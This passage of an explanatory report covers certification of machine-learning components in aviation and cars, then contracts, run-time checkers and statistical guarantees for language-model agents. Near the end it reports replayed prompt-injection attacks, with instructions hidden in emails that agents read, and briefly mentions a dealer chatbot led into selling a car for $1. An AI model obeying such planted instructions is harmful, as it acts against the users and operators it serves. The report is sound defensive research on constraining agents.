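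### The machine learning constituent

The draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, deals with this by defining a machine learning constituent, which is a bounded set of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Developers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance. It may contain several items of hardware and software or form part of one item.

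For TaxiNet, the constituent would include the network and the code that prepares camera images for it. The steering controller could stay outside and go through the usual software process. The constituent's boundary is a natural place for a component contract, because requirements from the conventional design process arrive there and the process for data and training begins.

As of the August 2025 draft, the first issue of the standard has a narrow scope:

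- It covers models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, so the model can't keep learning in service.
- It applies up to assurance level C. If the hazard assessment results in level A or B, developers can't use it.
- It covers both aircraft and air traffic management, but excludes information security and human factors. Deliberately planted backdoors would therefore need separate treatment.

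SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit on assurance levels guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also keeps the standard close to what testing can support, because level C allows at most one major failure in 100,000 hours. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In this approach, a specification is a set of measured limits, including a tolerated amount of error, and a model is acceptable if it meets them.

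The standard has taken longer than planned. The joint committee started work in 2019, and a first ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so developers may have the standard for six months before official examples of how to apply it are available. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is also due then.

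After the standard is published, authorities must still recognise it as a means of compliance before an applicant can meet the coming European rules by following it. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects them to do so. The paper describes the process as W-shaped, with a first V for designing and validating the model and a second for implementing and verifying it on the aircraft's own hardware. This separation matters because the same weights can give different outputs on different processors, as the examples of rounding error showed.

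### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began dealing with specific applications before it had general rules. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA issued it after applicants in certification projects proposed embedding neural networks. The condition requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in EASA's first guidance paper on machine learning.

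EASA published its first general proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It isn't yet in force. AVweb reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

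In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its guidance, called a concept paper. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). These levels describe how work is divided between people and machines, so a Level 1 system doesn't necessarily have a low assurance level.

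EASA's framework covers AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Three of the AI assurance requirements correspond to parts of a component contract: an operating domain, a level of performance, and evidence that this performance extends to new inputs. In a summary of the framework for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says the applicant needs evidence that the system works safely within its declared operating domain. The tests should include normal conditions, abnormal conditions and edge cases, and the amount of evidence should depend on the risk. EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for, and how operators will detect a change in the data after deployment.

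Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that current EASA guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the constituent's operating domain, with no critical gaps. Dividing each of the 16 attributes listed by Werner and colleagues into only two ranges gives 65,536 combinations. Running 59 failure-free tests in each would take 3.9 million tests and exclude only failure rates above 5% in any one combination. Coverage in this sense can show that developers haven't forgotten a condition, but not that failures are rare in every condition.

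EASA also expects applicants to verify that a model generalises, meaning that it performs as required on inputs not used in development. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average performance in service and on its training data. Developers use test data to stand in for future inputs, which they cannot observe in full. With 100,000 independent test images, the sampling formula used for perception contracts gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 0.4 percentage points above the measured one. This is precise enough to compare two networks, but 0.4 percentage points is 400 errors in 100,000 images, so a small generalisation gap does not mean that dangerous failures are rare.

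### NASA's list of evidence

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of evidence for NASA to help the US aviation regulator and the wider industry. They concentrate on networks that developers train on labelled data and then freeze, much as the draft standard does. The table lists their six kinds of evidence, with examples of what each could mean for TaxiNet.

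| Kind of evidence | Example for TaxiNet |
|---|---|
| Operating context | A list of taxiways, light and weather, linked to the aircraft's requirements |
| Requirements | Permitted estimates for each true position, with a check that the rules don't conflict |
| Data | Correctly labelled images that represent the listed conditions |
| Performance | Errors on test images, measured again on the aircraft's computer |
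| Architecture | Reasons for the choice of network and the code around it |
| Verification | Tests against the requirements and proofs about small image changes |

The list gives several methods from earlier sections a place in certification. For example, Agogino and colleagues count a closed-loop analysis based on a confusion matrix as evidence that the system meets its requirements, provided the developer also shows that the data behind the matrix represent real operation. They also check whether the test data cover every way in which a formal requirement can be satisfied. A dataset with thousands of images of an aircraft on the centre line might have none that test the rule for an aircraft at the taxiway's edge.

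They also say the main weakness of performance measurements is that average errors don't readily relate to safety objectives. The local specifications for TaxiNet show one way to relate them, since they distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. Where an engineer can derive such specifications, the failure rate to measure is how often the network violates them.

Agogino and colleagues don't say how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, though they intended to address this in a later revision. That question is the hardest one for a certifier, because an applicant can supply every item in the table and still have tested for only a small fraction of the hours that a failure limit implies.

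### ISO/PAS 8800 for cars

ISO/PAS 8800 extends existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. The British standards body BSI has published a worked example for a component that recognises traffic signs. The developers refine the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component, follow a safety lifecycle for it, and use the documents from each stage in an assurance argument, a structured case that links the claim of safety to the evidence for it.

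An assurance argument can combine different kinds of evidence, so it suits a component for which no single method is sufficient, though its strength still depends on what that evidence establishes. Since current verifiers have failed to prove robustness for traffic-sign networks, an argument for such a network would have to rely mainly on tests and on limits to how the rest of the car uses the result. For instance, a misread speed limit is less dangerous if the car also checks the sign against a map and never accelerates based on the camera alone.

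### Products close to certification

The official documents discussed here don't name any certified airborne product that contains a neural network. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would enable the certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's September 2026 summary lists no such certification among its recent results and describes AI in aviation as still moving from research into practical use.

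In one of several projects that have worked through what an application would involve, the Swiss company Daedalean and EASA studied a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. Their report *CoDANN II* considers the neural network together with conventional tracking software and a run-time check for unfamiliar inputs. This combination could make single-image errors less important, because a tracker can tolerate a missed detection if the next few are right. The combination would help much less if the network missed the same aircraft in every image.

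Christensen and colleagues cite a runway-sign classifier that its developers describe as certifiable at level C. The classifier uses two dissimilar networks, so the safety case depends on how often both misread the same sign. Engineers can realistically measure this rate on the pair as a whole at level C, but at level A the measurement would again take 3 billion hours.

An applicant with a collision-avoidance network can check it against the standard's tables. For a camera-based system such as TaxiNet, the applicant would have to declare an operating domain, set limits on the errors that matter there, and agree with the authority on how many independent failure-free hours are enough.

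## Can general-purpose language models be given component specifications?

TaxiNet returns two numbers, and engineers can measure the true value of both, so they know what counts as an error, though they may not know how large the errors can be. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any text and returns more text, and for many requests nobody has defined the correct answer. Some researchers want to specify the task the model performs, while others leave the model unspecified and write specifications for the parts around it.

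### Specifying the task

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, make the case for specifying tasks. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check whether an output accomplishes it. For a radio, the circuit diagram is the statement specification, and the voltages and currents expected at different points in the circuit are the solution specification. Sometimes one sentence provides both. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" says what to find, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. (Substitution confirms that −1, 0 and 1 are solutions, though it doesn't show that there are no others.)

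Requests to language models often don't make clear what is being asked, how to judge the answer, or both. In one example, a user wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but doesn't mention the states or the car. The model gives the flight time between the two European cities. It could have avoided the mistake by asking the user to clarify or by stating its assumptions. A question such as "Will AGI happen by 2027?" is harder to fix, because people don't agree on what artificial general intelligence is or how to grade an answer.

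Stoica and colleagues argue that five properties of engineered systems depend on specifications:

- Verifiability: engineers can tell whether the system works.
- Debuggability: they can find and fix a fault.
- Modularity: they can divide the system into parts and combine them.
- Reusability: they can use existing parts in new systems.
- Automated decision making: the system can act without a person checking each output.

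A car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new Chevrolet for $1. One proposed fix is to define a valid offer, such as by setting a minimum price, and check every offer against that rule. This would work with any model, but it covers only the price, so the chatbot could still misdescribe the warranty.

Stoica and colleagues partly concede the main objection to their programme, which is that people value being able to make vague requests of language models, and a full specification would remove much of that convenience. But a solution specification can be useful without describing how to do the task. For example, the proof assistant Rocq could check Claude's proofs about open-source libraries even though nobody had specified how to write them. Many everyday tasks have no such checker. No test can establish that an email is right, although Stoica and colleagues think less ambiguity would help even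 there.

### Format and content

Engineers can guarantee some properties of a language model's output by construction. A model writes its answer in small pieces, and conventional software can block any piece that would break a required format. The software can also require a field to contain a number, reject numbers outside a range, and refuse any action that isn't on a list. Like a clamp on a controller's output, these guarantees hold however bad the model is. Stoica and colleagues note that such formats describe an output's syntax more than its meaning.

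Suppose a customer buys a scarf for $18 and a hat for $24 in one order, then writes that the hat is fine but the scarf has a hole. The shop's model proposes a refund of $24. The customer gets $6 too much because the proposal passes every check: the output is in the right format, the amount is a number, refunds are a permitted action, and $24 is below the order total of $42.

The shop could ask the model which item was returned instead of how much to refund, and let ordinary code look up the price. The refund would then always match the price of the item the model named. But the model could still name the hat, and the code would then look up the price of the wrong item. No output format can rule that out, because the mistake comes from misreading the customer's message, and reading it is the job the shop needed a language model for.

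### Keeping the model out of the trusted core

In their October 2026 agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Xi Zheng, Ivan Ruchkin and colleagues accept that nobody can completely specify a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model or a model that also takes images). They would instead base the safety argument on parts that do have precise specifications, and treat the model's output as a proposal.

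In this design, a model turns images or text into an explicit description of the situation, such as a list of objects with their positions, which planning software then uses. The interface between the model and the planner defines the units, the coordinate system, the time each statement refers to, how uncertainty is expressed, and what the model should report when it can't determine something. A report of a pedestrian, for instance, should include the evidence for it and the conditions in which such reports are reliable, so that the planner has a basis for treating the report as uncertain.

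An independent tool checks the model's output wherever correctness has a formal definition. When the model writes a program or a formal requirement, the tool either accepts it or returns a counterexample, in which case the model tries again. An unreliable model needs more attempts, but a good checker keeps its errors out of the final result. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, a system in which a model translates traffic rules into a small formal language. Conventional software then validates the translation and builds driving tests from it.

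The checker also has to test the right property, as with proofs about conventional code. Zheng and colleagues add that a perception error can satisfy an interface's syntax and still invalidate all later reasoning. A list of objects that leaves out a pedestrian is well formed, and a tool that checks only the list can't detect the omission. For such errors the agenda relies on run-time monitors and a verified fallback controller, so it has the difficulty described earlier for monitors that need their own perception.

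### Contracts for robot modules

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, tested how many real failures an explicit interface could prevent. An embodied capability module, or ECM, is a separately published piece of robot software, such as one for navigation or grasping. Its contract adds five kinds of information to the usual description of inputs and outputs: behaviour, resources, permissions, recovery from failures, and compatibility between versions.

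One of their demonstrations uses a well-formed message that would send a robot arm to the wrong place. A module reports a target at (1, 0, 0) metres, measured from the robot's base. The next module expects positions measured from a camera that is 0.5 and 0.2 metres away from the base along the two horizontal axes and turned by 90 degrees. In the camera's coordinates, the target is at (−0.2, −0.5, 0). If the second module uses the original numbers, the arm misses by

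√(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.30 metres.

A check of message types accepts the pair. A contract that names the coordinate system exposes the mismatch before the robot moves.

For the main test, Qin and colleagues collected bugs that other people had documented in software built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for robots. They wrote contracts from the modules' published interfaces and froze the checker's code before the test. The checker predicted 10 of 32 bugs (31%) in one collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in another, while the best existing check found at most 19% in either. The first collection originally had 221 bugs, but the researchers removed build errors, faults inside single modules and other bugs that no interface check could find, so the contracts predicted about 5% of the original collection.

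Qin and colleagues knew about the bugs when they wrote the contracts, so they might have written the answers into them. To test this, they gave independent annotators 15 descriptions, each containing only the declared interfaces of two modules, and asked whether each pair would fail and why. The annotators found all six conflicts over coordinate systems, exclusive use of hardware and message-delivery settings, and correctly passed the pairs without a conflict. They did not find the version conflicts that the checker had inferred only from a changed fingerprint of the interface. The researchers then dropped that rule. The checker now reports a version conflict only if the new version renames, moves, removes or changes a named item that another module uses.

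The blind study supports the claim that people can see some conflicts from interfaces alone, but it covered only six cases, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. An automated agent later reconstructed the relevant contract fields without knowing about the bugs. It confirmed all 20 predictions that remain in the results and found three errors in the original coding. Correcting them lowered the score on the second collection from 71% to 62%. No second human team has yet rebuilt the contracts. The permission and recovery parts predicted no bugs, and every case came from ROS.

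The checker also assumes that each module's declaration is true. It can show that a grasping module and a camera use the same coordinates, but not that the grasping network will choose a good grip. Qin and colleagues expect contracts to become more important when language models plan a robot's tasks, because without them the planner has to infer each module's limits from incomplete descriptions.

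### Publishing the interface before training

Learned components can also exchange internal vectors, which people can't read. Separately trained networks usually encode the same information in different ways, so one can't use another's vectors directly. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) proposes publishing the interface before training the networks. The protocol states where in the computation the exchange happens, what the vectors must represent, and what the receiving network must be able to do with them.

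Two components can pass the same performance test and still be incompatible. In an experiment by Bagheri, eight tiny networks learned to look up the value paired with a key, and all eight did so perfectly. Four of them had also learned to make their intermediate vector follow a shared code. Bagheri then replaced one network's intermediate vector with another's. The receiving network was right 100% of the time when both networks had learned the shared code, and 35.65% of the time when neither had.

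A second experiment shows that such a contract covers only the information it specifies. Each network had to encode four facts in vectors, and the protocol defined the code for three of them. Those three transferred between networks with 95.3% accuracy. The fourth transferred with 25.6% accuracy, about what guessing among four values would give, even though each network could still recover it from its own vectors.

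Larger image networks could also exchange vectors, including networks trained after Bagheri had fixed the interface. But when a network's own vectors were replaced with another network's, its score (higher is better) fell from 0.485 to 0.361 in one direction and rose from 0.388 to 0.473 in the other. Passing the compatibility test therefore doesn't guarantee that an engineer can swap the parts without losing performance.

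Most of these tests used vectors that trained networks had produced. Full conformance would require the receiving network to work with every vector the protocol allows, and Bagheri doesn't claim to have shown that. The experiments also relied on tasks with known intermediate answers, such as the value of each fact. Specifying components of a general-purpose language model would require defining what its internal states mean, and Bagheri leaves open how to do this for open-ended pretrained models.

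### Contracts for agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database or issuing a refund. Its actions are easier to specify than its prose because every tool call has a name and definite arguments. *Agent Contracts* (2026) limits the time and resources an agent may use, and keeps the total budget fixed when one agent delegates work to others. These limits do not ensure that the work is correct.

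*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) specifies the outcome. Because many different answers can be acceptable, its contract defines a class of them, including declining to decide or passing the matter to a person. Ordinary code checks facts, such as whether a cited document exists and whether the numbers agree. A model grades the rest against written criteria, and the verdict can be pass, fail, or "indeterminate". The grading model is also a learned component, so engineers would need to bound its errors too.

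*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts without using a language model for the checking. One contract permits a refund only after an approval and only up to $42. ContrAgent tracks which conditions the agent has met so far. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, no later action could repair the violation, so ContrAgent blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, ContrAgent can report a missing confirmation only when the session ends, because the agent could still send it until then.

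They tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit rules, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker version of Gemini, putting the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence that engineers can enforce a rule about actions without specifying the model. But the benchmark suits the method because its rules already form an explicit tree of conditions. For another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues turned 37 rules from written policies into contracts, leaving out those that depend on facts in the company's database.

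The mistaken refund of $24 for an $18 scarf would satisfy the refund contract if the agent had approval. Xiao and colleagues found the same weakness when they replayed recorded attacks on 22 models. The attacks used instructions hidden in emails and other documents that the agent read. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the harm was in the agent's written reply. The rest used tool calls whose arguments were all legitimate values.

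### Statistical guarantees

When engineers can't exclude wrong content, they can try to limit how often it occurs. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) extends conformal prediction to written answers. The model produces several answers to each question, and a verifier scores them, giving better answers lower scores. In the basic version of the method, engineers record the lowest score among the correct answers to each calibration question, then set a threshold from these scores as they would from measured errors. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores at or below the threshold. With a target of 95%, this set contains a correct answer with probability at least 95%.

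This is a limited guarantee about content. The set may also contain wrong answers, and the user has to choose among them. If the model produces no correct answer for more than 5% of questions, no threshold can reach the target. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, which is a strong assumption for a model that accepts any text.

Agents are harder to analyse because they take many steps. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical bounds for independent trials don't apply to the steps directly. Engineers can instead count each complete run as one trial, as with a vehicle's errors.

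The strongest evidence on combining agents comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026). The study ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, through pairs of agents in which the first handed its work to the second. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its contract. In 6,000 of the tasks, both agents used the same small Mistral model. The first agent failed on 39.4% of these tasks and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks. Instead, both failed on 36.3%, which is 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed.

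The handoff could explain part of this, because bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But in a separate test, two agents using the same model never saw each other's work, and both still failed in about 84% of the cases where either did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association but didn't remove it, and choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference. A company that uses a second copy of a model to review the first copy's work therefore gets much less protection than it would if the two copies failed independently.

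Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that doesn't assume independence. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The engineer measures how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds, and puts a confidence interval around each of the 14 rates. An optimiser then finds the lowest probability of all four succeeding that is consistent with those intervals. In a test with 717 tasks, this lower bound was 41.2% with 95% confidence, compared with an observed rate of 53.3%. Without the measurements for groups of three, the bound was only 24.6%.

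A guaranteed success rate of 41.2% is too low for most uses. An engineer who can run all four agents on the same tasks would get a higher guarantee by counting the tasks on which all four succeed, since 382 successes in 717 independent tasks support a lower bound of about 50%. The calculation that gives 41.2% is useful when nobody has yet run the whole system. Better models would raise the figures. When Grok 4.5 replaced the first agent, it failed on only 1.7% of tasks, though the second agent also failed on every one of those.

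Code could check whether the result was correct in all of these tasks, so each task had a solution specification in Stoica and colleagues' sense. Without one, nobody could have counted the failures. The guarantee also covers only the mix of tasks, the arrangement of agents and the model versions that were tested. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* likewise states that when a supplier replaces the model, the contract can stay the same, but engineers have to measure its probabilities again.
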